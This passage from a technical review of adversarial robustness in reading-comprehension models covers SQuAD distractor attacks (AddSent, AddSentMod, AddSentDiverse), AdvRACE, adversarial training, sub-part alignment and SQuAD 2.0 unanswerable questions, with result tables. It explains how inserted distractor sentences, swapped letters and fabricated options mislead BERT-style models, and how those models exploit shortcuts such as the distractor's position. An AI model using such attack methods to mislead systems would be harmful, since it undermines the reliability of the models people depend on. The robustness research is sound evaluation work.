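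| Mnemonic Reader, single | 2017 | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 56.0 |
| QANet | 2018 | 84.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 55.7 |
| BERT-large | 2019 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 30.4 | 71.1 |
| BERT-base | 2020 | 88.5 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2020 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 21.6 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2021 | 91.5 | 59.7 | 31.8 | 68.8 |

The ordinary scores come from slightly different sets of questions. The 2017 figures cover the sample of 1,000, QANet's covers the test set, and the rest cover the full development set, so differences of a point or two in the gap are not meaningful.

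The QANet scores come from *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018). The model scored about six points higher than the Mnemonic Reader on ordinary questions but no higher on altered ones. Yu and colleagues had enlarged its training data by translating paragraphs into French or German and back, and they suggested that the resulting noise made the model more robust. They did not report an adversarial score for a version trained without the extra data, so the suggestion is untested.

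The BERT-large scores come from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019). The BERT-base scores and RoBERTa-large's adversarial scores come from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The RoBERTa row in that paper's table has exact match and F1 swapped, because it lists an F1 lower than exact match, which is impossible. The RoBERTa-base scores, each an average of four training runs, and RoBERTa-large's ordinary score come from *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021).

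An adversarial score can rise because the model answers more questions correctly in the first place or because distractors cost it less. The two parts add up:

$$\Delta\,\text{AddSent} = \Delta\,\text{ordinary F1} + \text{reduction in gap}$$

The AddSent score rose by 25.4 points from single BiDAF to RoBERTa-base. Higher ordinary accuracy accounts for 16.0 of those points, and a smaller drop from distractors accounts for the other 9.4. The rise from the Mnemonic Reader, the most robust reader of 2017, to RoBERTa-base was 13.1 points, of which 13.0 came from ordinary accuracy. So RoBERTa-base lost about as much to distractors as the Mnemonic Reader had four years earlier.

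The larger RoBERTa scored 18.3 points higher than BERT-base under AddSent but only 5.4 points higher on ordinary questions, so most of its advantage under AddSent came from losing fewer points to distractors. It still fell well short of human performance, losing 14.6 points under AddOneSent compared with 3.4 for people.

The gap can mislead when models' ordinary scores are far apart, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. Logistic regression had a smaller gap (27.2 points) than BERT-large, but it kept only 46% of its ordinary score under AddSent, compared with 67% for BERT-large. KAR, a 2018 model that draws on WordNet, is a more informative comparison. Yang and colleagues report that it scored 83.5 on ordinary questions and 60.1 under AddSent, nearly level with BERT-large despite an ordinary score 8 points lower. Its information about word relations may have helped it identify when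 a distractor was about something else. But AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet, so KAR may have had an advantage on this test that it would not have on others.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) ran both attacks on a large collection of SQuAD models and found that adversarial F1 rises roughly linearly with ordinary F1. Models that score higher on ordinary questions thus tend to be more robust, even without special training. The trend only loosely predicts how individual models perform, as KAR and the Dynamic Chunk Reader show.

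Some published scores do not belong in the table. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, reported 65.7 under AddSent and 74.3 under AddOneSent for an ordinary BERT-base, about 10 points above the figures from Liu and colleagues. *QAInfomax* (2019), which states that it counted the worst answer to each question, reported 51.0 and 63.4 for the same kind of model. Wu and colleagues probably averaged over every row of the released files, including the originals. Doing the same with the BERT-base scores in the table gives about 67 and 75, close to what they reported. Their scores for DeBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, were 86.5 and 89.1, which are probably also too high by the 2017 rule.

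The two worst-case BERT-base scores differ by three points, even though both teams trained the same kind of model on the same data. Many of the improvements that papers in this area report are smaller than that, which is a reason for caution in interpreting them.

Several of these teams were testing a method that raises adversarial scores without training on distractors. During training, a program slightly alters the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increases the model's errors, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found that this raised BERT-large from 61.0 to 63.5 under AddSent and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary questions. The method closed 11.6% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions but only 6.4% of the gap under AddSent, and they concluded that the better adversarial score came largely from better ordinary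 reading.

Later versions of the method narrowed the gap further. Liu and colleagues used it while pre-training BERT-base. Their model scored 4.2 points higher under AddSent and 1.2 points higher on ordinary questions than a model given ordinary pre-training for about the same time. In 2021, Yang and colleagues applied one alteration to every occurrence of a word in the passage and another to every occurrence in the question. RoBERTa-base gained 5.0 points under AddSent and 0.8 on ordinary questions. This brought its AddSent score to 64.7, still nearly 28 points below its ordinary score.

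### AdvRACE

All these results concern extractive question answering on one dataset. Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, applied the idea to RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese middle and high schools with four options per question. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, has four altered versions of the 4,934-question test set.

The first version adapts AddSent. The program swaps nouns and numbers in the question for their neighbours in GloVe and replaces at most one other word with its antonym, since two antonyms can cancel out ("likely to obey" and "unlikely to disobey"). If it finds nothing to change, as with 28.9% of questions, it inserts "not". It then joins the altered question to one of the question's own wrong options, so it doesn't need a list of fake answers, and puts the resulting sentence at a random place in the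 passage. It does this twice, with different replacement words and a different wrong option. For a question about what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, one added sentence reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood."

The second attack imitates typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters inside important words, so that "parking" becomes "pakring". The other two attacks replace the three wrong options and leave the passage and question unchanged. One uses a model trained to find answers in passages to pick plausible but incorrect phrases from the text, and the other uses a language model to write new options.

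Si and colleagues tested BERT-large and three other pre-trained encoders, all trained on the original RACE data. Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each set. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Added sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
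| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong options from the passage | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Wrong options from a language model | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

With two added sentences, BERT did no better than random guessing among four options, while ALBERT, the best model on the original test, lost about a fifth of its score. The stronger models were also more robust to swapped letters, but not to options written by a language model, where all four models lost between 17% and 19% of their original scores. Robustness to one kind of alteration therefore does not reliably predict robustness to another.

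Taking wrong options from the passage was the most damaging attack for the three stronger models. RACE's correct answers usually paraphrase the text, so after this change only the wrong options match the passage word for word. Si and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' reliance on matching text. In SQuAD, by contrast, an exact phrase match between question and paragraph helped the model resist the distractor.

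The annotators judged at least 98% of the sampled questions in every altered set understandable and answerable. Si and colleagues attributed the annotators' mistakes to ordinary misreading, but that explanation fits poorly with their perfect score on the original questions. The added sentences may have confused a few annotators, though samples of 50 are too small to tell.

They also tried two attacks that they left out of the benchmark. The first replaced words in ways chosen to mislead RoBERTa. Like AddAny, it transferred poorly to other models, which lost between 4 and 6 points while RoBERTa lost 13. The second automatically paraphrased the sentences of the passage, an approach Jia and Liang had avoided. The annotators judged 15 of 50 paraphrased items unanswerable, 13 of them because the paraphrase had lost information needed to answer the question.

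## What models learn when trained on distractors

If models fail on distractor sentences because they rarely meet any in training, an obvious remedy is to add some to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Crowdsourced corrections for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they ran only AddSent's three automatic steps and kept the raw sentences, clumsy grammar included. They trained one model from scratch on the original data plus the altered copies, and another on the original data alone. These are the F1 scores:

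| Test set | Trained on original data | Trained with raw AddSent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on distractors appears to solve the problem almost completely on AddSent, but the retrained model scored 31 points lower on AddSentMod. AddSentMod builds its distractor sentences the same way as AddSent but puts them at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. Neither change should matter to a reader who checks what the sentence is about, and the model trained on the original data did equally badly on both tests.

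Jia and Liang inferred that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers. Both would have helped in training, because the last sentence of every altered paragraph was the distractor and the fake answer "Jeff Dean" was almost never right. A model can learn either pattern without learning that a sentence about NBC does not answer a question about ABC. But AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

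### The position of the distractor

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned a SQuAD-trained BiDAF model on adversarial items. Only 400 items were enough to close more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its ordinary performance fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model was using the distractor's position at the end of the passage. That would also explain the drop in ordinary performance, since some ordinary questions have their answer in the last sentence.

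Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, trained the smallest ELECTRA model on 700 randomly chosen AddOneSent items, then tested it on paragraphs with their sentences in the usual order and shuffled. Its F1 rose by 10.3 points in the usual order and by 4.9 points when shuffled, so about half of the gain depended on the order. Some of the rest may come from memorizing particular questions, because the paper does not describe removing the 700 training items from the 1,787-item test set.

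*Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar failure on questions about story plots. Models trained with a distractor at the end did almost as badly as untrained ones when the distractor came first.

Marcus (2024) reports the most extreme result in *Power in Numbers*, which used the language model GPT-3.5 to write five distractors for each SQuAD question. A small ELECTRA model trained with one of these distractors at the end of each paragraph scored 84.2 F1 on test items of the same kind. It scored 34.4 when there were two distractors at the end, as if it had skipped the last sentence and chosen the one before it. With a single distractor at the front, it scored 24.1, worse than a model never trained on distractors.

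### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both cues from the training data. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also replaces AddSent's fixed list of fake answers with randomly chosen answers of the same type from other SQuAD training questions. A fake name can then be that of any person who answers another question, so a model no longer benefits from learning to reject a few familiar names.

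The tested model was a stronger relative of BiDAF that uses ELMo, and adversarial items made up 20% of its training data. Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, the study used two variants that keep AddSent's fake answers but move the distractor sentence, either to the front or to a random place. All the adversarial scores count the model's worst result among several versions of each item.

| Training data | Unaltered | AddSent (end) | Front | Random place | AddSentMod |
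|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Jia and Liang changed the distractor's position and its fake answers together, and the middle row separates the two effects. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Jia and Liang were therefore right that the model relied on both cues, at least for this model, but position mattered far more. When the distractor was placed at random, 77% of the model's errors were answers taken from the distractor.

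Training with AddSentDiverse gave up 2.6 points on AddSent itself, where ignoring the last sentence is a good strategy, and gained 30 on AddSentMod.

Wang and Bansal then varied only where the training distractors went:

| Place in training | F1, distractor at end | F1, distractor at front |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |
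| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |

They explained the pattern with a simple formula. Let $X$ be the distractor's place counted from the front of a training paragraph, and $Y$ the number of sentences after it. In a test paragraph of $n$ sentences, a model that has learned both distributions should suspect sentence $a$ in proportion to

$$P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a)$$

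If the training distractor always comes last, $Y$ is always 0, so the second term is 1 for the last sentence of any paragraph and 0 for every other sentence. If the distractor is placed at random, the term is almost the same for every sentence. The formula also correctly predicts that when the test distractor is at the end, a model trained with the distractor in third place does slightly better, and one trained with it in sixth place does much better. The sixth sentence of a SQuAD paragraph is often the last or close to it.

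The fake answers had a smaller effect. With random placement, a model trained on the fixed list dropped from 77.4 to 73.7 when the test used new fake answers. A model trained on varied answers stayed at about 77.

### Antonyms and the remaining errors

AddSentDiverse removes two ways of spotting a distractor without reading it, but the model still has to tell "foreign" from "domestic". Word representations learned from context are poor at this, since antonyms occur in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore used WordNet to give the model two extra markers for each word of the question and passage. The first shows whether a synonym of the word appears in the other text, and the second whether an antonym does.

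| Model | Unaltered | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| SQuAD only, with markers | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse and markers | 84.49 | 78.91 |

They concluded that the markers help only when combined with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD has too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use the markers. The AddSent scores don't support this, as the markers added about two points with or without adversarial training. The combination made a difference on ordinary questions, where the markers recovered almost all of the 1.2 points lost through adversarial training. The earlier caveat about KAR applies here too, since AddSent and the markers both use WordNet.

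About two-thirds of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In another third (46 cases), it answered from the distractor. Most of those distractors either had a changed name, which the markers do not cover, or were malformed and did answer the question.

### Other kinds of alteration

AddSentDiverse still uses AddSent's swaps and grammatical rules, so the sentences a model trains on closely resemble those in the test. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, tested whether training on AddSentDiverse carries over to other alterations. They trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD 2.0, which lets a model abstain, with and without AddSentDiverse items.

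| Alteration in the test | F1 without AddSentDiverse | F1 with AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractors | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| Paraphrased question | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Synonyms in the answer's sentence | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Distractor added, answer's sentence removed | 77.8 | 70.9 |

The training carried over well to a second distractor but hardly at all to paraphrased questions. It did harm in the last row, where the passage no longer contains the answer and the model should abstain. A likely reason is that AddSentDiverse leaves the true answer in the passage when it alters an answerable question. The model only has to prefer that answer to the distractor, so it can learn to ignore an inserted sentence without learning to abstain when the answer is missing.

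Training on equal shares of all the alterations raised the score in that last test to 91.4 but lowered F1 on unaltered questions from 81.2 to 78.8. Maharana and Bansal avoided this loss by using a program to search for better proportions, which raised F1 on unaltered questions to 81.7.

In their tests, the model trained on the equal mixture scored 79.4 with two distractors but, oddly, only 68.0 with one. Marcus found a similar pattern in small ELECTRA models trained with four or five distractors at the end of each paragraph. They scored above 70 with two or more distractors at the front but below 40 with just one there, which Marcus could not explain. Perhaps the models learn to detect and avoid groups of sentences that echo the same question. A single distractor at the front would then lack both that cue and the familiar position. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, high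 scores with several distractors are weak evidence that a model can reject a single one.

### Sub-part alignment

Another approach is to change how the model chooses an answer. In an ordinary BERT reader, a close match on most of the question's words can outweigh a mismatch on the one word that matters. Chen and Durrett built a model that compares the question with the passage piece by piece.

Software first splits both texts into verbs and the phrases that go with them, such as who did something and when. It links each verb to its phrases, and links phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game". The model then aligns every piece of the question with a piece of the passage. BERT turns each piece into a list of numbers, and the score for an alignment is

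$$f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i S(q_i, c_{a_i}), \qquad S(q, c) = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{c}$$

where $c_{a_i}$ is the passage piece matched to question piece $q_i$. Neighbouring pieces of the question must match pieces no more than three links apart in the passage. The piece containing "what" or "who" should land on the answer, and an ordinary BERT model then extracts the exact span from that sentence.

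Suppose the question asks what day Super Bowl 50 was played on, and the distractor is "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th, 1991." The verb matches perfectly, and "what day" matches the date. But to choose that date, the model must match "Super Bowl 50" with "The Champ Bowl", because the real Super Bowl is elsewhere in the passage, and this poor match lowers the total score.

Chen and Durrett trained the model on SQuAD 1.1 without any distractors. For each question, a program started from the known answer and used word overlap to work out a target alignment, and training pushed its score above those of the alternatives. These are the F1 scores, with the adversarial columns covering altered items only:

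| Model | Ordinary | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| Sub-part alignment | 84.7 | 47.1 | 60.1 |

The model scored about 8 points higher than BERT under attack and 3 points lower on ordinary questions. The overall AddSent scores, 65.8 for the model and 61.8 for BERT, understate the gain under attack because they include unaltered items.

The requirement that the pieces fit together accounts for only part of the gain. On questions that the software could parse, BERT scored 39.2 under AddSent. A version that matched each piece independently scored 46.8, and the full model scored 50.5. Universal triggers lowered the full model's score by 2.0 to 5.6 points, depending on the type of question, much less than they lowered BERT's.

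The score is a sum of separate matches, so an experimenter can see which match is weak and forbid it. Chen and Durrett required any question phrase containing a name to match a passage phrase with the same name. F1 on adversarial items rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the model could then answer only 60% of the questions. At the same coverage, it worked better to have the model abstain whenever its weakest match scored too far below its strongest. BERT's confidence was no use for deciding when to abstain, because its most confident answers were often wrong. BERT may be confident in these cases because the distractor repeats most of the question.

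The model was weaker at matching verbs. In one example, it confidently matched two verbs, which forced it to pair "Luther's 95 Theses" with "Jeff Dean".

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested a related design, in which one network selects evidence from the text and a second receives only that selection. If the first leaves out the distractor, the second cannot use it. Across five tasks, including SQuAD, these models' scores often fell by less than 10% under the strongest attack, compared with 11% to 27% for models that read the full text. But the benefit varied with the distractor's position and wording. Training the first network on evidence marked by people did not reliably help, and models trained this way lost 4 to 10 points more under attack than those trained without it.

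### The 2026 ELECTRA study

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported that adversarial training had nearly eliminated the problem. They trained ELECTRA-base on a mixture of 80% ordinary SQuAD items and 20% AddSent items, then tried two additions. One gave extra weight to items containing negation. The other used software to find names, dates and places in the passage of the same type as the correct answer, and trained the model to score the correct answer above them:

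$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{S_{\text{correct}}} + \sum_i e^{S_{\text{wrong},i}}}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of a span's start and end scores. This is a direct attack on type matching, because the model is penalised for liking any other span of the right type. The scores are exact match:

| ELECTRA-base | SQuAD | AddSent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.46 | 68.90 | 16.56 |
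| 80-20 mixture | 89.97 | 88.43 | 1.54 |
| Mixture, negation weighted | 90.07 | 88.93 | 1.14 |
| Mixture, entities contrasted | 90.73 | 89.89 | 0.84 |

The gap shrank from 16.56 points to 0.84, a reduction of 94.9%, but the study gives several reasons to doubt that the model became that robust.

The main concern is overlap between training and test items. The AddSent file that Hugging Face hosts has 3,560 items, all from SQuAD development paragraphs, and no separate training portion. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent items and described no held-out split, but their scores suggest that there was one. Every AddSent score they report after adversarial training corresponds to a whole number of items out of 1,780, exactly half the file. For example, 89.89% is 1,600 out of 1,780. The 68.90% score for ordinary training does not correspond to a whole number out of 1,780, so it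 probably comes from a different set of items.

The file contains several versions of most questions, with the same paragraph and answer, so splitting it in half would leave versions of the same question in both halves. If a question has four versions and each goes into either half at random, a version in the test half has a 7 in 8 chance of having at least one other version in the training half.

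The ordinary test questions may also overlap with the training data. The study's training mixture included 10,570 SQuAD examples, the same number as in the development set, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD*. If these are the same questions, the model was trained on the answers to both tests. *ELECTRA* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports 84.5 exact match for the base size and 89.7 for a model with three times as many parameters. The 2026 model scored higher than both on ordinary questions, which is consistent with overlap. But a smaller ELECTRA's score on ordinary questions fell from 78.16 to 62.85 after training on an 80-20 mixture, which would be surprising if the mixture had included those questions. The evidence favours overlap but is not conclusive.

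The error analysis is also doubtful. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attributed 40.4% of the smaller model's errors to negation, the largest category, but AddSent's rules do not insert words like "not". The category may simply count passages that contain a negative word, and the study does not report how common such words are in the items the model answered correctly. Weighting negation gained only 0.50 points, about nine items out of 1,780, while contrasting entities gained 1.46. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that the mixture had already fixed most negation errors, but the result is equally consistent with negation having caused few errors in the first place. The tables also count 2,089 errors in 3,560 items, which implies a score of 41%, but the reported score is 53.99%.

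Even with a clean split, a model could still learn where distractors appear and which fake answers they use. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh changed neither, and they left other adversarial datasets to future work. By their measure, the BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained in 2017 closed 89% of its gap on AddSent but only 13% on AddSentMod, which changes both the distractors' position and the fake answers.

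## Rule-swapped and crowdsourced unanswerable questions compared

AddSent adds a sentence to the passage and leaves the question unchanged. But the first of its four steps, which writes an altered version of the question, can produce a test item by itself. For example, it turns the question about ABC into "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The original paragraph does not answer this question, so a model given both should abstain.

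Rajpurkar and colleagues made a set of rule-swapped unanswerable questions, labelled RULEBASED, while building SQuAD 2.0 in 2018. Researchers call an unanswerable question and its passage a negative, so these items are rule-based negatives. The team wanted to know whether a program could write unanswerable questions that challenge models as much as those written by people.

An AddSent distractor only has to avoid answering the original question, but an unanswerable question made by a swap must have no answer anywhere in the paragraph. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, made similar swaps and give examples of questions that can still be answered. In one, the passage says the game Twilight Princess came out in North America in November 2006 and in Japan the following month. Swapping the place in "When was Twilight Princess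 launched in North America?" produces a question about Japan, which the passage also answers. In another, "Chopin's father married who?" became "Chopin's mother married who?", and the sentence about the wedding answers both. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe no human check on their rule-based negatives, so some of those probably had answers too.

### How crowdworkers wrote their questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for their crowdsourced questions. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, because a program can spot an off-topic question by counting the words it shares with the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, a span of the type the question asks for. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?" and the paragraph mentions no company, a model can abstain without checking any facts. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via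 Reading Comprehension*, 65% of the negative examples had no plausible answer.

One SQuAD 2.0 paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible answer because it is the name of a legal measure and appears right after the treaty.

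The workers, hired through the platform Daemo, each received a whole article from SQuAD 1.1. For each paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that were impossible to answer from its text and highlighted a plausible answer to each. They also saw the paragraph's existing SQuAD 1.1 questions, which encouraged them to write unanswerable questions that looked like answerable ones.

A tutorial showed how to adapt an existing question. It took "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaced the UN agency with "the local government", which the paragraph mentions without reporting its views. The plausible answer was the UN agency's definition. The official example was therefore itself an entity swap, but the replacement came from the paragraph rather than a list of similar words.

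Workers earned $10.50 an hour and were advised to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, which comes to about $1.23 for up to five questions. A 25-paragraph article would take an estimated 3.2 hours. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions: 43,498 for training, 5,945 for development and 4,332 for testing. The training set has about twice as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, while the development and test sets have roughly equal numbers.

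### Human accuracy and label errors

Other crowdworkers then answered every question in the development and test sets. They saw answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together and knew that every paragraph had some of each. For each question, they either highlighted an answer or marked it unanswerable. Each question received 4.8 responses on average, and the final response was chosen by majority vote, with ties broken in favor of answering. People scored 89.0 F1 on the development set and 89.5 on the test set. The human score for SQuAD 1.1, 91.2, came from one person's answers instead of a vote, so comparing the two scores does not show how much harder the new questions are for people.

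Faulty questions account for some of the 11 points that people lost. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that the paragraph did answer seven. Later estimates vary. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2019), three raters judged a sample of crowdsourced questions and considered 5% answerable. Gautam and colleagues' three raters considered 17% answerable. These samples are small, and Gautam and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately, so the true rate is uncertain.

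Other questions are unanswerable only because they make little sense. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) quotes "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

Swapped questions compare fairly well by the same standard. Gautam and colleagues' raters judged 78% of the swapped questions unanswerable, against 83% of the crowdsourced ones, and found the swapped questions about as relevant to the passage but slightly less fluent. Their program made more careful swaps than AddSent, changing one word or name at a time, taking replacement names from the same passage and picking the most natural-sounding antonym. The 2018 rule-based negatives might therefore have received lower ratings.

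### The 2018 comparison

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared rule-based and crowdsourced negatives with a third kind, made using a method from Clark and Gardner that pairs existing SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article. The method picks paragraphs by TF-IDF, a score for how well two texts match that gives more weight to shared words that are rare elsewhere. TF-IDF negatives need no rewriting, but the new paragraph may be barely relevant, lack a plausible answer, or happen to contain the right one.

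The comparison used three models, all of which learn to estimate the probability that a question has no answer. BNA is the BiDAF variant with an added no-answer score. The other two are versions of DocQA, a later recurrent reader by Clark and Gardner, one with ELMo's word representations and one without.

Each model was trained and tested separately on each kind of negative. The answerable test questions were the same every time, and the test sets had roughly one negative for every answerable question. To keep the training data comparable, the team generated automatic negatives only for the 285 training articles that also had crowdsourced ones. These are the F1 scores, with each architecture's score on the ordinary SQuAD 1.1 test set for reference:

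| Model | SQuAD 1.1, no negatives | TF-IDF negatives | Rule-based negatives | Crowdsourced negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNA | 77.3 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

All three models scored highest on the rule-based set and lowest on the crowdsourced set, SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 15.4 points below the best score on either of the other sets, but that figure is the gap to the TF-IDF set. The gap to the rule-based set is 22.0 points.

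Each model had trained on the kind of unanswerable question it was tested on, so unfamiliarity does not explain the low scores on crowdsourced questions. These remained hard for models that had trained on more than 43,000 of them. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, by contrast, lost most of their effect on models trained on distractors built the same way.

Label errors explain only a small part of the gap. If 7% of the crowdsourced negatives have answers and a model gives those answers every time, it loses 3.5 points overall, because negatives make up half the test. The rule-based set presumably contains label errors too, so they would explain less than 3.5 points of the gap.

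### What the scores measure

Each score in the table mixes two abilities. Let $A$ be the average F1 on answerable questions, $N$ the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and $u$ the share of questions that are unanswerable. Then

$$F_1 = (1-u)\,A + u\,N \approx \frac{A + N}{2}$$

when the two kinds are equally common. Always abstaining ($A = 0$, $N = 100$) therefore earns 50.1 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0 and 48.9 on the test set. On the development set, the three models beat that by only 12.5 to 17.5 points.

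Rajpurkar and colleagues reported only the combined scores, but a rough calculation gives some idea of the detection rates, where detection means abstaining on an unanswerable question. As an illustration, assume that DocQA with ELMo scored no more than 85.8 on the answerable questions in each set. That was its score on SQuAD 1.1, where it never had to consider abstaining. The formula then gives a minimum for $N$:

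| Negatives | Overall F1 | Minimum share detected |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 83.0 | $2 \times 83.0 - 85.8 = 80.2\%$ |
| Rule-based | 89.6 | $2 \times 89.6 - 85.8 = 93.4\%$ |
| Crowdsourced | 67.6 | $2 \times 67.6 - 85.8 = 49.4\%$ |

The assumed 85.8 comes from different articles, and each point added to it lowers all three minimums by a point.

The true detection rate for rule-based negatives must lie between about 93% and 100%, but the rate for crowdsourced negatives is much less certain. It would be about 65% if the model scored 70 on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. It could also be 93%, but only if the model scored about 42 on the answerable questions, which would mean wrongly abstaining on many of them. The combined scores therefore show that the model was much worse at telling crowdsourced negatives apart from answerable questions, though they do not prove that it missed more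 crowdsourced negatives than rule-based ones.

### Plausible answers as distractors

When a model answers an unanswerable question, its answer may be the plausible one that the crowdworker highlighted. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked how many of these errors on the development set matched the highlighted span exactly. The share was 48.6% for BNA, 55.0% for DocQA, 54.9% for DocQA with ELMo and 46.4% for people.

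They concluded that the plausible answers work as distractors. This seems right for the models, because about half of their errors landed on a plausible answer even though a paragraph contains thousands of possible spans. The similar share for people is harder to interpret, because people made far fewer errors and some of those may not have been errors at all. When a paragraph does answer a supposedly unanswerable question, the span that the worker highlighted may be the correct answer, and a careful reader who chose it would be marked wrong.

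### Later models on SQuAD 2.0

Pre-trained encoders closed most of the gap to human performance within a few years. Gautam and colleagues trained six of them on SQuAD 2.0 and averaged three training runs for each. The table compares their development scores with the best 2018 score and the human score of 89.0. ALBERT is a more compact variant of BERT.

| Model | F1 | Points below people |
|---|---|---|
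| DocQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 21.4 |
| BERT-base | 76.0 | 13.0 |
| BERT-large | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8 | 7.2 |
| ALBERT-base | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 85.2 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.8 | 0.2 |

RoBERTa-large performed as well as people on this test, though distractor sentences still lowered its performance far more than theirs. The best system on the official leaderboard, a combination of several models, scored 93.2 F1 on the test set, nearly four points above the human score.

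*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested large language models on 10,000 of the development questions. Given instructions but no worked examples, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, answered 28.9% of them before training on SQuAD 2.0 and 5.4% after. The trained version had an exact-match score of 94.2, compared with 86.3 for people on the full development set.

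At this level, label errors matter. Sekharan and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna judge, without seeing the official labels, whether the passage supported each answer that Claude and Gemini gave to a question labeled unanswerable. It accepted more than 90% of the answers from each model. If it was right, at least 7.7% of the questions labeled unanswerable have answers, based on Claude's responses, or 10.3% based on Gemini's. That is close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found by hand. But GPT-6 Luna accepted more than 90% of every group of answers it judged this way, so it may be lenient. If the 7% estimate is roughly right, the trained Llama model abstained on some questions that the passage answers, which would mean it had partly learned the dataset's labeling patterns, including the mistakes.

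### Partial repetitions

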